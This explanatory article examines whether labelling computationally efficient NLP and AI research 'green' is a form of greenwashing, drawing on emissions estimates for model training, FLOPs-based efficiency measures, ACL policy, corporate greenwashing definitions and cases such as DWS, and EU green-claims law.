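# Greenwashing in AI and NLP research: why efficiency alone does not make work green

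## Green AI and the measurements behind it

Greenwashing means presenting something as better for the environment than the evidence shows. Most discussion of it concerns companies and their products, but since about 2019 machine-learning researchers have used the word "green" for methods and models that need less computation than the alternatives, and some of their colleagues have objected. An early objection came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (Hershcovich, Bingler and colleagues, 2022) compared using "green" to mean only efficient with greenwashing. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what a saving in computation does for the environment. Judging that requires knowing how computation causes emissions and what the researchers who chose the word "green" decided to measure.

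### From computation to emissions

A machine-learning model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to correct it. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to translate a sentence. Developers also choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers or the size of each correction. They do not know the best settings in advance, so they train the model repeatedly with different ones and keep the version that performs best. This process, called hyperparameter search, may produce thousands of discarded versions, and training each one uses electricity.

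The work runs mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A chip turns nearly all the power it draws into heat, and the data centre uses more electricity to remove that heat. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.58, every kilowatt-hour of computing needs another 0.58 kilowatt-hours for cooling and other support. The carbon intensity of electricity is the amount power stations emit per kilowatt-hour, which varies with place and time of day. Emissions are usually given in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

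Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, put these steps together for language models:

energy (kWh) = PUE × hours × average power (watts) ÷ 1,000

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

One of their cases was the larger version of the Transformer, a translation model, which drew about 1,515 watts on eight GPUs for 84 hours. The machine used 127 kWh, or 201 kWh after applying the 2018 world average PUE of 1.58. At the US average at the time of 0.954 pounds of CO2e per kWh, training emitted 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of CO2e. The same run would have emitted half as much on a grid with half the carbon intensity.

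The electricity for this run cost about $24 at the 12 cents per kWh that Strubell and colleagues assumed. That price covers little or none of the damage from the emissions. Economists call this an externality, meaning harm that falls on people or ecosystems other than those who cause it and is not included in the price. A research paper can also leave it out by reporting a model's accuracy but not the resources used to reach it.

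### The first estimates for language models

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that developing a model emitted far more carbon than training it once. In the complete logs for one of their own models, a system for analysing sentence structure, they found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, enough to keep about 60 GPUs running the whole time. They estimated that one training run of such a system emitted 39 pounds of CO2e, and that the run plus all the tuning and experimentation emitted 78,468 pounds, about two thousand times as much.

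"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" gives its largest estimate, 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many model designs automatically. It compares this with 126,000 pounds for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel. The search had improved English-to-German translation by 0.1 points of BLEU, a standard quality score. Nobody had metered the search. The paper multiplied the power draw of a GPU machine by a running time inferred from another team's paper, and later researchers disputed the result.

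They recommended that authors report training time and a model's sensitivity to its hyperparameters, and that researchers prioritise efficient algorithms and hardware. They also called for fairer access to computing for academics, perhaps through a publicly funded shared centre. They argued that renewable electricity does not settle the matter, because its supply is limited too and a family's home might make better use of the energy than a neural network.

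### Red AI and Green AI

A month later, *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a position paper from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, introduced the label. It started from an estimate that the computation behind leading models had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. It used the term "Red AI" for research that pursues record accuracy through massive computation, in effect "buying" better results. A linear gain in accuracy takes an exponentially larger model. For example, the image-recognition network ResNeXt used almost 35% more computation per image than ResNet and was half a percentage point more accurate.

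"Green AI" first defined its title term as research that produces new results without raising computational cost, and ideally while lowering it. The 2020 journal version, which Hershcovich and colleagues quote, loosened this to research "taking into account the computational cost, encouraging a reduction in resources spent". Under either definition, a paper qualifies by how it treats computational cost, and the environmental benefit is expected to follow. "Green AI" also describes much of Red AI as valuable and calls for a better balance between the two, not for an end to Red AI.

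To show where the cost arises they wrote a short equation:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

The computation behind a result R is proportional to the product of three quantities. E is the computation that a single example takes, D is the amount of training data, and H is how many times the researchers train the model with different hyperparameters. All three were growing. Training Grover, a language model whose 1.5 billion parameters give it a high E, took two weeks on 256 of Google's TPU chips and cost an estimated $25,000. D grew from 3 billion word fragments for the language model BERT in 2018 to 32 billion for XLNet, which outperformed it the following year. An example of a high H is a single architecture search in which a Google team trained more than 12,800 networks.

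Because the terms multiply, an increase in one can cancel a saving in another. Someone who halves the computation per example and then tries twice as many settings uses as much computation as before. Schwartz and colleagues similarly complained that most existing work on efficiency lowered E at inference and ignored the rest. They also called the equation a simplification. It leaves out how many times training passes over the data, and it treats every experiment as requiring the same computation, though a setting that enlarges the model increases the computation per example. It also has no term for the queries a model answers once it is in a product, which may continue for years, although Schwartz and colleagues did note that efficient inference can matter more than efficient training in production.

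For evidence that the field neglected efficiency, "Green AI" took 60 papers from three conferences and noted what each gave as its main contribution. Accuracy was the aim in 90% of the papers from ACL, the leading NLP conference, 80% of those from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% of those from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% at ACL and 20% at CVPR argued for a new efficiency result. A footnote adds that 55% of the NeurIPS papers included mathematical bounds on how fast a method learns, which "Green AI" counts as a concern with efficiency. Sixty papers is a small sample for three conferences, but accuracy leads by so much at ACL and CVPR that a larger sample would be unlikely to reverse the result.

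### Why FLOPs?

Judging models on efficiency as well as accuracy requires a way to measure efficiency. Schwartz and colleagues considered five measures. Carbon emissions are the quantity to reduce, they wrote, but the same run emits different amounts depending on where and when it takes place, so laboratories could not use emissions to compare models. Electricity use avoids that problem but depends on the hardware. Running time also depends on the hardware, and on other jobs running on the machine. The number of parameters depends on neither, but it is a poor guide to the amount of computation. For example, AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has more parameters than ResNet but needs far fewer operations.

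"Green AI" proposes counting floating-point operations, which the paper abbreviates as FPO but are now usually called FLOPs. These are additions and multiplications on numbers that can have a fractional part, and anyone who knows a model's design can count them without running it. Multiplying a 1,000-by-1,000 table of parameters by a list of 1,000 inputs takes a million multiplications and almost a million additions, or about two million FLOPs, regardless of the chip or the country.

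Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) is a sensible way to compare algorithms but an odd basis for an environmental label. Schwartz and colleagues chose not to measure carbon or electricity because they vary with the grid and the machine, yet these two factors strongly affect how much harm a computation does. They argued that FLOPs are tied to energy use because the count reflects the work the machine performs. They also acknowledged that the count ignores memory, which can use additional energy, and that two implementations of the same model can do very different amounts of work.

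Green AI also aimed to let "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" write papers that leading conferences would accept, and FLOPs serve this second aim better than the first. When a record result requires hundreds of specialised chips, most universities cannot reproduce it, let alone beat it. Students can still compete if reviewers also give credit for doing nearly as well on a hundredth of the budget.

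### The label becomes policy

Conferences quickly adopted the word "green". In 2021 the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, the field's main scholarly society) added a *Green and Sustainable NLP* track, which Schwartz and Strubell chaired. Their introduction to the track opens with the carbon footprint and expense of NLP experiments, then asks for better reporting, efficient methods and better measures of efficiency. It lists runtime, parameters, floating-point operations and dollar cost as examples of such measures, but not energy or carbon. The North American chapter's *Area Descriptions* for NAACL 2021 are more direct, defining "Green NLP" as work that mainly aims "to measure or reduce the amount of compute required to build effective models". By that definition, green means computationally efficient. EMNLP, another large conference, also had a "Green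 NLP" area that year.

A working group appointed by the ACL's executive committee, whose members included Schwartz and Strubell, surveyed the community in July 2021. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports the 312 responses. About 56% of respondents were moderately or very concerned about the field's environmental footprint. Three quarters named training as a pressing cause, and only a fifth named inference. Most of those with no concern at all thought the impact of NLP research was negligible compared with things like air travel, and several thought the ACL was the wrong body to deal with climate change. In the year before the survey, 57% of respondents had been unable to run an important experiment because they lacked computing power, while the 15 respondents who each had more than 100 GPUs together held 86% of all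 the GPUs reported. The respondents were volunteers and none were in Africa, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

When Arase, Blunsom and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient NLP policy document*, put the group's proposals out for comment that November, they gave exclusion from research as the first problem and the environment as the second. The plan was to reduce the computational costs of NLP and "thereby mitigate some of these concerns". Notes from a seminar in June 2022, which Dodge, Gurevych and colleagues, in *Efficient and Equitable Natural Language Processing in the Age of Deep Learning*, edited, list three recommendations:

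- new instructions for authors and reviewers, with a matching question on the review form
- a permanent efficiency track at all future conferences
- badges to encourage authors to submit code and data

None of the three, as listed in the notes, mentions energy or emissions. One participant in the notes was less worried about efficiency, which already interested many people, than about carbon emissions, especially given the desire for more GPUs. The two aims of Green AI can conflict here, since a student who gains access to a GPU cluster will presumably use it and so produce more emissions.

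The executive committee approved the policy on 2 April 2022, according to ACL's list of resolutions. It is less clear how binding the policy is. ACL's *Conference Handbook* lists it among the policies that conferences "must follow", but according to the notes that Dodge and colleagues edited, the chairs of individual conferences can choose to ignore it. Parts of it took effect. EMNLP opened an efficiency track in 2022, and that year NAACL awarded 175 badges for open code, 98 for releasing a trained model and 20 for reproducible results, by Lee and colleagues' count. Since EMNLP 2025, accepted papers have included their authors' answers to a checklist that covers the computation used, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

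The name has since changed. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for these conferences, now has an area called "Efficient Methods for NLP", a more accurate name, and none called "Green NLP". The word "green" is still in common use outside the conference programmes, and the paper by Schwartz and colleagues has more than a thousand citations in Scopus.

### Relative and absolute reduction

*Efficient Methods for Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey by Marcos Treviso and colleagues, defines a more efficient system as one that produces the same output with fewer resources. Improving efficiency in this sense gives a relative reduction, which means less energy, carbon or water per unit of work, such as a query or training run. An absolute reduction means less energy, carbon or water in total within a stated boundary and period.

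Suppose a translation service answers a million queries a day at 2 watt-hours each, using 2,000 kWh. Its engineers switch to a new model that needs 1 watt-hour per query, a relative reduction of 50%. If the number of queries stays the same, daily use falls to 1,000 kWh, and the absolute reduction is also 50%. If the service becomes so much cheaper or faster that people send it three million queries a day, it uses 3,000 kWh, 50% more than before, even though each query uses half as much energy.

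A relative reduction in computation is enough to help the student with a laptop, because an experiment that used to take eight GPUs and now runs on one is within reach regardless of how others use the technique. Warming, however, depends on total emissions. FLOPs per result, the cost equation and the 2021 definition of "Green NLP" all concern the work needed for one result or one model, so an improvement on any of them is a relative reduction. Whether it leads to an absolute reduction also depends on how many models people train, how often they run them, and which machines and sources of electricity they use.

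## What greenwashing means in finance and marketing

The word "greenwashing" comes from a 1986 essay by the New York environmentalist Jay Westerveld about notices that asked hotel guests to reuse their towels to save the environment. Reusing towels does save some water and energy, but Westerveld objected that the hotels did little else to reduce waste and that the practice cut their laundry bills.

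Greenpeace published a book on "greenwash" days before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and the *Oxford English Dictionary* added "greenwashing" in 1999. Regulators were already pursuing some misleading claims under general laws against deceptive advertising. Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, counted 37 environmental cases that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought in the 1990s, then none until 2009, when it brought five. One of the five concerned disposable plates that the retailer Kmart sold as biodegradable. The plates may well have decomposed in compost, but the FTC alleged that customers usually sent them to landfills, incinerators or recycling plants, where they would not decompose within a reasonably short time.

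### Intent, truth and audience

Delmas and Burbano define greenwashing in two ways that do not quite match. The first is misleading consumers about a company's environmental practices or a product's environmental benefits. The second is combining poor environmental performance with positive communication about that performance. A heavily polluting steelmaker that accurately advertises a 10% cut in its emissions fits the second definition, even if the advertisement misleads nobody. A company that misleads consumers by exaggerating a good environmental record fits only the first.

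TerraChoice, a Canadian environmental marketing firm, judged individual products. Its report *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010) sorts misleading claims into seven types, regardless of the seller's motives or overall record.

In June 2023 the three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and pensions, and financial markets, agreed on a definition of greenwashing. ESMA's *ESAs put forward common understanding of greenwashing and warn on risks* (2023) defines it as statements, actions or communications about sustainability that "do not clearly and fairly reflect the underlying sustainability profile" of a company, financial product or service. The authorities say misleading claims can arise "either intentionally or unintentionally".

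Scholars disagree about whether greenwashing has to be deliberate. Bowen (2014), in *After greenwashing*, observed that the academic definition had recently narrowed towards deliberate conduct. The management scholar Pascual Berrone, in an interview for strategy+business' *Getting Beyond Greenwashing*, acknowledged the debate and said that for him the word implies intention. Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Greenwashing*, adopted a definition that implies a deliberate act, but noted that many cases result from error or miscommunication by companies trying to follow disclosure standards. The supervisors' broader definition makes sense for a regulator, since an investor loses as much from a careless claim as from a dishonest one. It also makes the accusation milder than it is under Berrone's definition, which implies bad faith.

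The definitions agree more that a true statement can be greenwashing. A selective account can fail to reflect a product "fairly" even if every sentence is accurate, and several of TerraChoice's seven types allow true claims. The definitions differ again on who must be misled. Delmas and Burbano specify consumers. The European supervisors include investors and other market participants, and require only that the practice "may be" misleading. TerraChoice compared claims with published guidelines and did not test whether shoppers believed the claims. None of the three mentions readers of research papers, but critics of "green" NLP have since applied the idea to them.

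### TerraChoice's seven sins

Five of the "sins" need little explanation:

- **No proof:** a claim without accessible evidence, such as an unsupported percentage of recycled content in tissues.
- **Vagueness:** a term too broad to have a clear meaning, such as "all-natural", which also describes arsenic.
- **Irrelevance:** a true but useless claim, such as "CFC-free", when the law bans CFCs anyway.
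- **Fibbing:** a false claim, such as a non-existent certification from Energy Star, the US energy-efficiency label.
- **Worshiping false labels:** a seal that gives the impression of an outside endorsement. TerraChoice bought one online for $15.

The other two matter most for claims about efficiency, because a seller can commit them even when the figure is accurate and well documented. The "hidden trade-off" means calling a product green based on "an unreasonably narrow set of attributes". TerraChoice's example is paper from a sustainably harvested forest. Making the paper also uses energy, emits greenhouse gases and pollutes air and water, and these effects may matter as much as the harvesting or more. A plainer name is a narrow-attribute claim.

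TerraChoice set no threshold for "unreasonably", though much depends on that word, since every environmental claim leaves something out. It accepted Energy Star as a legitimate label although the label covers only energy, so a seller can make a claim about one attribute if the claim is presented as only that. The problem arises when a seller calls a product "green" because it uses less energy. TerraChoice described green as a ladder, with water, energy, toxic substances and recycled content as rungs, and advised companies not to "mistake a rung for the top". It found this problem most often in building products, where green claims based on a single benefit most commonly cited air quality, energy or recycled content.

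The "lesser of two evils" is a claim that may be true within a product category but distracts from the harm the whole category does. TerraChoice suggested organic cigarettes and fuel-efficient sport-utility vehicles (SUVs) as possible examples. Suppose an efficient SUV burns 9 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres, an ordinary SUV 12 and a small car 6. A buyer who chooses the efficient SUV instead of the ordinary one saves 3 litres, but a buyer persuaded by the claim to choose it instead of the small car burns 3 litres more. The advertised figure is correct in both cases. Unlike the hidden trade-off, which leaves out other harms from the same product, the lesser of two evils leaves out better choices elsewhere.

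### How common is it?

Between March and May 2010, TerraChoice's researchers visited 19 shops in Canada and 15 in the United States and recorded every home or family product that made an environmental claim. They found 5,296 products with 12,061 claims. Two analysts independently assessed each product using the seven sins of greenwashing and guidelines from the FTC, Canada's Competition Bureau and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the project lead settled disagreements. At least one sin applied to more than 95% of the products. "No proof" was the most common, at 70.1%, and vagueness affected 67.3%.

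A green product could be among the 95% that failed without being a fraud. One bad claim was enough to fail a product that made several, and a manufacturer whose claim was true still committed the sin of "no proof" if it didn't make the evidence easy to find. Fibbing was the rarest sin. TerraChoice advised shoppers to buy "green" products even if they were suspicious of them, because most greenwashing is exaggeration and the product is probably somewhat greener than the alternatives.

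The figures for the hidden trade-off are especially unreliable. They fell from 71.3% of products in 2009 to 27.4% in 2010, and TerraChoice attributed at least part of the drop to a change in how it defined and applied the category. It did not estimate how large a part, so readers cannot tell from the figures whether companies improved, only that the count depends heavily on how an analyst defines and applies the category. The figures for false labels are also inconsistent, at 30.9% of products in one passage and more than 32% in another.

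TerraChoice also had a commercial interest in the subject. It advised companies on green marketing and was joining UL, a large testing and certification company, while recommending certification as a remedy for greenwashing. Public authorities have found lower but still substantial rates. Calamai and colleagues cite a 2022 Australian review of 247 businesses, 57% of which made misleading environmental claims, and a 2020 international check of around 500 websites, 40% of which contained such claims. These are percentages of businesses and websites, so they are not directly comparable with TerraChoice's. Together, the reviews are good evidence that weak green claims are common, though they provide little evidence of how many of those claims are true but too narrow.

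### The DWS case

DWS is a fund manager whose main owner is Deutsche Bank. It was due to be renamed Deutsche Asset Management in November 2026, according to Investment Week's *DWS Group rebrands to Deutsche Asset Management* (2026). From 2019 its US website carried a policy that required analysts to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors in their valuations, recommendations and research reports. DWS also promoted its "ESG Engine", a tool that graded thousands of companies and other issuers from A to F. In a magazine article that DWS paid for, headed "When ESG is in your DNA", a senior executive said every DWS investment team used the tool to make decisions. The firm's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the published version still had "every".

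According to a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the firm's American arm, *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), some senior portfolio managers did not know about the policy or were unsure whether it applied to them. The firm had no formal process for checking whether anyone had consulted the ESG Engine. In 2018 and 2019, the ESG integration team was one employee in Frankfurt, who made occasional checks. A larger team later sampled research notes from January to November 2020 and found that about 54% of those on shares and 21% of those on bonds and similar investments mentioned ESG criteria. DWS left the policy and the article online.

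The firm agreed to pay $19 million without admitting or denying the findings. News reports often give $25 million, but that total includes $6 million for a separate case about money-laundering controls (SEC, *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations*, 2023).

DWS replied in its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* that the SEC had found no misstatements in its fund prospectuses and had not found that its staff ignored ESG factors, only that they failed to document their work consistently. That is largely fair. An analyst might consider ESG factors, find nothing important and leave them out of the note, and the SEC acknowledged that such a note would not show what the analyst had considered. DWS also said the order made clear that there was no intent to defraud. The SEC's wording is weaker. It said the violations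 "may rest on a finding of simple negligence", so it did not need to decide whether there was intent.

In April 2025 prosecutors in Frankfurt fined DWS a further €25 million. They said its claims to be a "leader" in ESG and to have ESG as "an integral part of our DNA" did not correspond to reality, according to IPE, a magazine for institutional investors. DWS accepted the fine, which it said was for a "negligent administrative offence". The prosecutors said they had looked into the same behaviour as the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025). Greenpeace called the fine Germany's highest penalty for overstating the sustainability of products, according to Courthouse News' *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined $27 million for 'greenwashing'* (2025).

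Both penalties were for negligence, so the case fits the European supervisors' definition of greenwashing better than Berrone's. Neither penalty depended on measuring the funds' environmental effects. DWS was penalized for describing a process that it could not show its staff were following. That is a different fault from calling a whole product green based on a true claim about one attribute.

### European law on green claims

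EU consumer law now addresses that second fault directly. Directive 2024/825, which lawyers call EmpCo (short for "empowering consumers for the green transition"), extends the EU's list of banned commercial practices. Its rules have applied since 27 September 2026. When dealing with consumers, a business may no longer:

- make a generic environmental claim unless it can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance relevant to the claim
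- make an environmental claim about a whole product or business when the claim concerns only one aspect of it
- display a sustainability label that has neither a certification scheme nor a public authority behind it
- use carbon offsets as grounds for saying that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions
- present something the law requires of all products in the category as a special feature of its own

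The directive's preamble lists "green", "eco-friendly" and also "energy efficient" as examples of generic claims. A business can avoid the ban on these by stating clearly, in the same place, what the claim refers to. For example, "climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging comes from renewable sources is specific. The seller must still be able to support it. Nothing on the list covers the "lesser of two evils", a true claim that distracts from the harm done by the whole product category, so a manufacturer may still advertise an SUV's fuel consumption if the figure is right.

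These rules apply to businesses that market goods or services to consumers in the EU, wherever the business is based. They do not cover advertising between businesses, and they would not normally apply to a conference paper. *Greenwashing im Visier* (2026), an article on a German financial news site, explains that the rules do cover the marketing of financial and insurance products. The change may be modest in some countries. In *Neue EU-Richtlinie gegen Greenwashing*, the German campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe welcomed the national rules that implement the directive and said they confirmed what German courts had already decided.

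A second law, the Green Claims Directive, would have gone further. Proposed by the European Commission in March 2023, it would have required companies to back explicit environmental claims with scientific evidence and have an independent verifier check them before publication. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, and negotiators cancelled the planned final round of talks. A company selling in the EU must therefore be able to defend its claims if challenged, but EU law has no general requirement to have them checked in advance.

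### Greenhushing

Stricter policing of greenwashing leads some companies to say nothing about their environmental work, to avoid the risk of an accusation. Researchers call this greenhushing. In 2011, Delmas and Burbano classed such companies as "silent green firms" and warned that tighter rules could discourage helpful claims as well as misleading ones while terms like "biodegradable" remained unclear. Rural tourism businesses in England's Peak District mentioned only 30% of their sustainability measures online, though fear of criticism is just one possible reason. When companies stay silent, customers have less information for choosing between products, and competitors have less to copy.

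Delmas and Burbano favoured requiring companies to disclose their environmental practices and have third parties audit the information, so that consumers and investors could check what the companies advertised. Mandatory disclosure, which some researchers and lawmakers also want for AI models, would make greenhushing harder too, because companies could no longer withhold the figures.

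## The case against calling efficient NLP green

The comparison with greenwashing takes up one paragraph of the 2022 paper by Hershcovich and colleagues, which is mostly about how NLP researchers should report emissions. Three of the five authors had previously used a language model to look for "cheap talk" in companies' climate disclosures, which may be why they looked to finance for a parallel. Their argument has four steps:

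1. Calling NLP research "green" suggests that it solves the field's environmental problem.
2. Researchers give it that name for its efficiency alone.
3. However efficient it becomes, the research still uses resources, emits greenhouse gases and does other harm.
4. The name is therefore misleading, whatever its users intend.

Hershcovich and colleagues put this more cautiously, writing of "a risk" that people will see efficiency as the solution and saying that the green branding "potentially" implies it. They want to avoid something like corporate greenwashing but do not accuse anyone of it. They accept that the word "green" has raised awareness and that the people behind the ACL's efficiency policy had good motives. They say Schwartz and colleagues "certainly do not argue" that efficiency is enough for sustainability. Because their argument does not depend on bad faith, it fits the European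 supervisors' definition of greenwashing, which covers unintentional claims, but does not fit Berrone's.

### Is efficiency the only ground?

Conferences called work "green" for efficiency alone, or almost alone. NAACL's 2021 definition of "Green NLP" covered only measuring or reducing computation. As Hershcovich and colleagues point out, computer scientists were pursuing efficiency long before they considered its environmental side. Efficient programs are faster and cheaper to run, so an author could call a familiar kind of work "green" without changing anything about it. Westerveld made a similar objection to the hotels' towel notices.

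The people who promoted the "green" label were interested in more than efficiency, including how to estimate emissions. Hershcovich and colleagues say the ACL policy aims to minimise emissions, but its first concern was exclusion from research, and its title uses the word "efficient", not "green". Their criticism therefore applies better to the conference areas called "Green NLP" than to the policy.

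Hershcovich and colleagues find the usual meaning of "green" too narrow in another way. Jin and colleagues, in their framework for judging the social impact of NLP, counted Green NLP only as a way to limit harm that NLP itself causes. Hershcovich and colleagues would also include work that helps the environment elsewhere, such as detecting corporate greenwashing, an example they gave in their conference talk.

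### Would anything count as green?

Efficient research still uses resources, but so does everything else we call green, including bicycles and wind turbines, so using resources can't by itself disqualify it. Hershcovich and colleagues also argue that efficiency can "at best" prolong the present situation. A laboratory that emits 100 tonnes of CO2e a year takes ten years to emit 1,000 tonnes, or twenty if it halves its emissions. That does only prolong the situation, but the extra ten years are worth having, especially if the electricity supply becomes cleaner in the meantime.

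The last slide of their talk sets an even higher standard: "Efficient is not enough – net positive impact needed". Yet they say in the paper that nobody can measure net impact objectively, because it depends on people's priorities and on forecasts of how the technology will be used. They even tell authors not to assess it with the reporting form proposed in the paper. A standard that nobody can check is a poor way to decide which work may be called green. The paper also contains a more practical standard, that authors whose work has no positive impact should at least give enough information for others to discuss how to reduce the harm.

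The argument works better if it does not require green things to use no resources. A method that needs fewer operations may still do a great deal of harm, and counting operations does not measure that harm. Nor does it show whether total emissions have fallen or whether another harm, such as water use, has grown. This is TerraChoice's objection to narrow-attribute claims, and it allows that some things are green. An NLP method might even meet the EU's standard for generic green claims, but that would require evidence about more than computation.

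### Green compared with what?

A defender of the label could reply that "green" is comparative, like "quiet". Buyers understand that a quiet car still makes some noise. *Green AI: Systematic Review and Guidelines* (Nisar, Tapp and Linguraru, 2026) quotes Schwartz and colleagues as defining Green AI in comparative terms, as research that is "more environmentally friendly and inclusive".

Hershcovich and colleagues answered this in their talk with a slide that reads "'Better than some alternative' ≠ sustainable". That is correct, but it does not apply to an author who claims only that their work is better than some alternative. A more useful reply is that such an author has to name the alternative. Rojahn and Grum (2025), in *Green AI: A systematic review and meta-analysis*, propose placing AI systems on a scale from "less green" to "more green". Authors would state the unit of comparison,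 such as one training run or one task done to a given accuracy, and then compare the system with its own earlier version, the best existing system, or a way of doing the task without AI.

Whether an efficient model is green can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose that sorting a batch of emails takes 100 watt-hours with a large language model, 40 with a compressed version of it and 1 with a list of keywords. The compressed model uses 60% less energy than the large one but 40 times as much as the keywords. It is greener for someone who would otherwise have used the large model, but not for someone for whom keywords would have been enough. The same problem arises with TerraChoice's example of a fuel-efficient SUV.

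Hershcovich and colleagues also tell authors not to present relative, efficiency-related improvements as absolute ones. Under this rule, the developers of the compressed model may write that it uses 60% less energy per batch than the original, but not that they have cut the energy used for sorting email by 60%. "Green" could mean either, so an author who intends only the relative claim is better off giving the figure and the baseline.

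### Has the word misled anyone?

Hershcovich and colleagues offer no survey or experiment on how readers understand "green". They say that most NLP researchers are unaware of their environmental impact, but their evidence is a count of papers that mention matters such as energy use. An author who knows that energy use matters may still leave it out through habit or lack of space. Researchers could fairly easily test readers' understanding directly by showing two groups the same abstract, with the method described as "green" for one group and "efficient" for the other, and asking both how the method affects total emissions.

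Later attempts to define the term provide some indirect evidence. Rojahn and Grum collected nine definitions of Green AI and classified each by its main emphasis. They put the 2020 definition by Schwartz and colleagues under energy consumption and carbon footprint, although it mentions computational cost and "resources spent" but not energy or carbon. Another of the nine, from a 2023 paper by Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, describes approaches to building AI models "that are environmentally friendly and inclusive". Nisar and colleagues quote almost the same phrase from Schwartz and colleagues, but with the word "more".

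In one case specialists treated a definition about computation as a definition about carbon, and in the other a comparative claim seems to have become an absolute one. Hershcovich and colleagues worried about this kind of misunderstanding. Two examples do not show that it is common, particularly as Rojahn and Grum may have been classifying the whole paper by Schwartz and colleagues rather than just the sentence they quoted.

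Neither the European supervisors nor TerraChoice required proof that anyone was misled, so by their standards the argument does not need an experiment. Without one, though, the evidence supports the claim that "green" could mislead readers of NLP papers, but not that it usually does.

### Papers and advertisements

A company that calls a product green hopes to sell more of it. A research paper sells nothing directly, and it usually explains how its results were obtained. Its readers also tend to know the subject, so they are much better placed to question a claim than a shopper reading a label. *A Systematic Review of Green AI* (Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz, 2023) examines 98 studies and classifies 85 as addressing mainly academic readers and only five as addressing the general public. Academics wrote 75 of the studies without a co-author from industry.

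Researchers still have something to gain from calling their work green. Publications and citations help them get jobs and grants, and a conference area called "Green NLP" gives them another place to submit work on efficiency. The word "green" may also make a technical paper seem more important than "efficient" would. These rewards are smaller and less direct than a company's profits, but they give researchers a similar reason to use the label.

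Researchers are also less accountable than companies, according to Hershcovich and colleagues. Investors and customers increasingly expect companies to keep their environmental commitments, whereas researchers "can shake off responsibility by transferring it to practitioners" who use their methods. A researcher who publishes a more efficient model seldom has to find out how many people ran it or what electricity they used. DWS paid penalties in two countries because it could not support what it said about its investment process, while a researcher who makes an unsupported "green" claim in a conference paper risks a bad review, or perhaps a correction.

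The difference matters less if a company repeats the claim that a method is green. The company can cite the paper, while the researchers can say that the environmental effects depend on how the company uses the method. Neither then has to show that total emissions fell.

Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that if conferences required climate reporting and rewarded good results, researchers could use the reports themselves for greenwashing unless someone checked them. They suggest checking them with the kind of language model that already analyses company disclosures.

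### What Green AI papers measure

The argument rests on the premise that "green" research deals with little besides efficiency, and reviews of the literature largely support this. In July 2022, Verdecchia and colleagues searched for papers whose titles combined words such as "green" or "sustainable" with terms for AI. They kept 16 of the 190 results, then added 82 more papers by following citations to and from those 16. Of the 98 studies, 81 dealt with energy efficiency, 20 with carbon footprint and 9 with the broader "ecological footprint", with some counted in more than one category.

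They did not report how many studies stopped at energy, but their totals imply that between 69 and 78 of the 98 studies did (70% to 80%), provided that every study fell under at least one heading. The lower figure assumes that no study dealt with both carbon and ecological footprint, and the higher figure assumes that all nine ecological studies also dealt with carbon.

Verdecchia and colleagues found that the studies were also narrow in other ways. Half looked only at training, and 17 looked only at inference. Researchers used laboratory experiments in 73 studies and field experiments in just 6. Only one study was mainly about the rebound effect, in which an efficiency gain leads to extra use that cancels part of the saving.

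How the reviewers chose the studies affects these results. They left out research on specialised hardware, partly because they considered it marginal to the definition by Schwartz and colleagues, so a study of how to make chips with lower emissions had little chance of inclusion, however environmentally relevant. Most of the 98 studies also came from citations and not from the title search, so many of the researchers may never have called their work green. The earliest study dates from 2015, four years before Schwartz and colleagues introduced the term. The review is good evidence of what researchers in this area measured, but weaker evidence of why they used the word "green", if they did.

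Verdecchia and colleagues concluded that reducing AI's environmental impact to energy alone was "overly simplistic", and proposed a definition that covers all the natural resources AI uses. Clemm, Wimalawarne and colleagues (2024) took a similar view in *Towards Green AI*, noting that researchers often ignore hardware manufacture, transport and electronic waste because these are harder to quantify than computation. They would extend "Green AI" to any measure that reduces any kind of environmental impact during a system's life.

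### How can a saving be 115%?

Of the 98 studies, 27 gave an energy saving as a percentage, and Verdecchia and colleagues reported that these savings ranged from 13% to 115%. The upper figure is impossible, because a system that saves 100% of its energy already uses none. The same range appears in the journal version of the review, so specialist readers do not always catch implausible environmental claims.

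Verdecchia and colleagues attributed the 115% to Zhang, Davoodi and Hu (2018), in *Exploring Energy and Accuracy Tradeoff in Structure Simplification*, who removed redundant units from trained neural networks. They did not report a saving of 115%. They reported a reduction in energy of "up to 11.50×", meaning that the original network used 11.5 times as much energy as the simplified one. The figures behind this ratio are in a doctoral dissertation by Zhang (2019), *Towards Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems*. The energy needed to classify one image fell from 288.88 to 25.11 microjoules:

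ratio = 288.88 ÷ 25.11 ≈ 11.50

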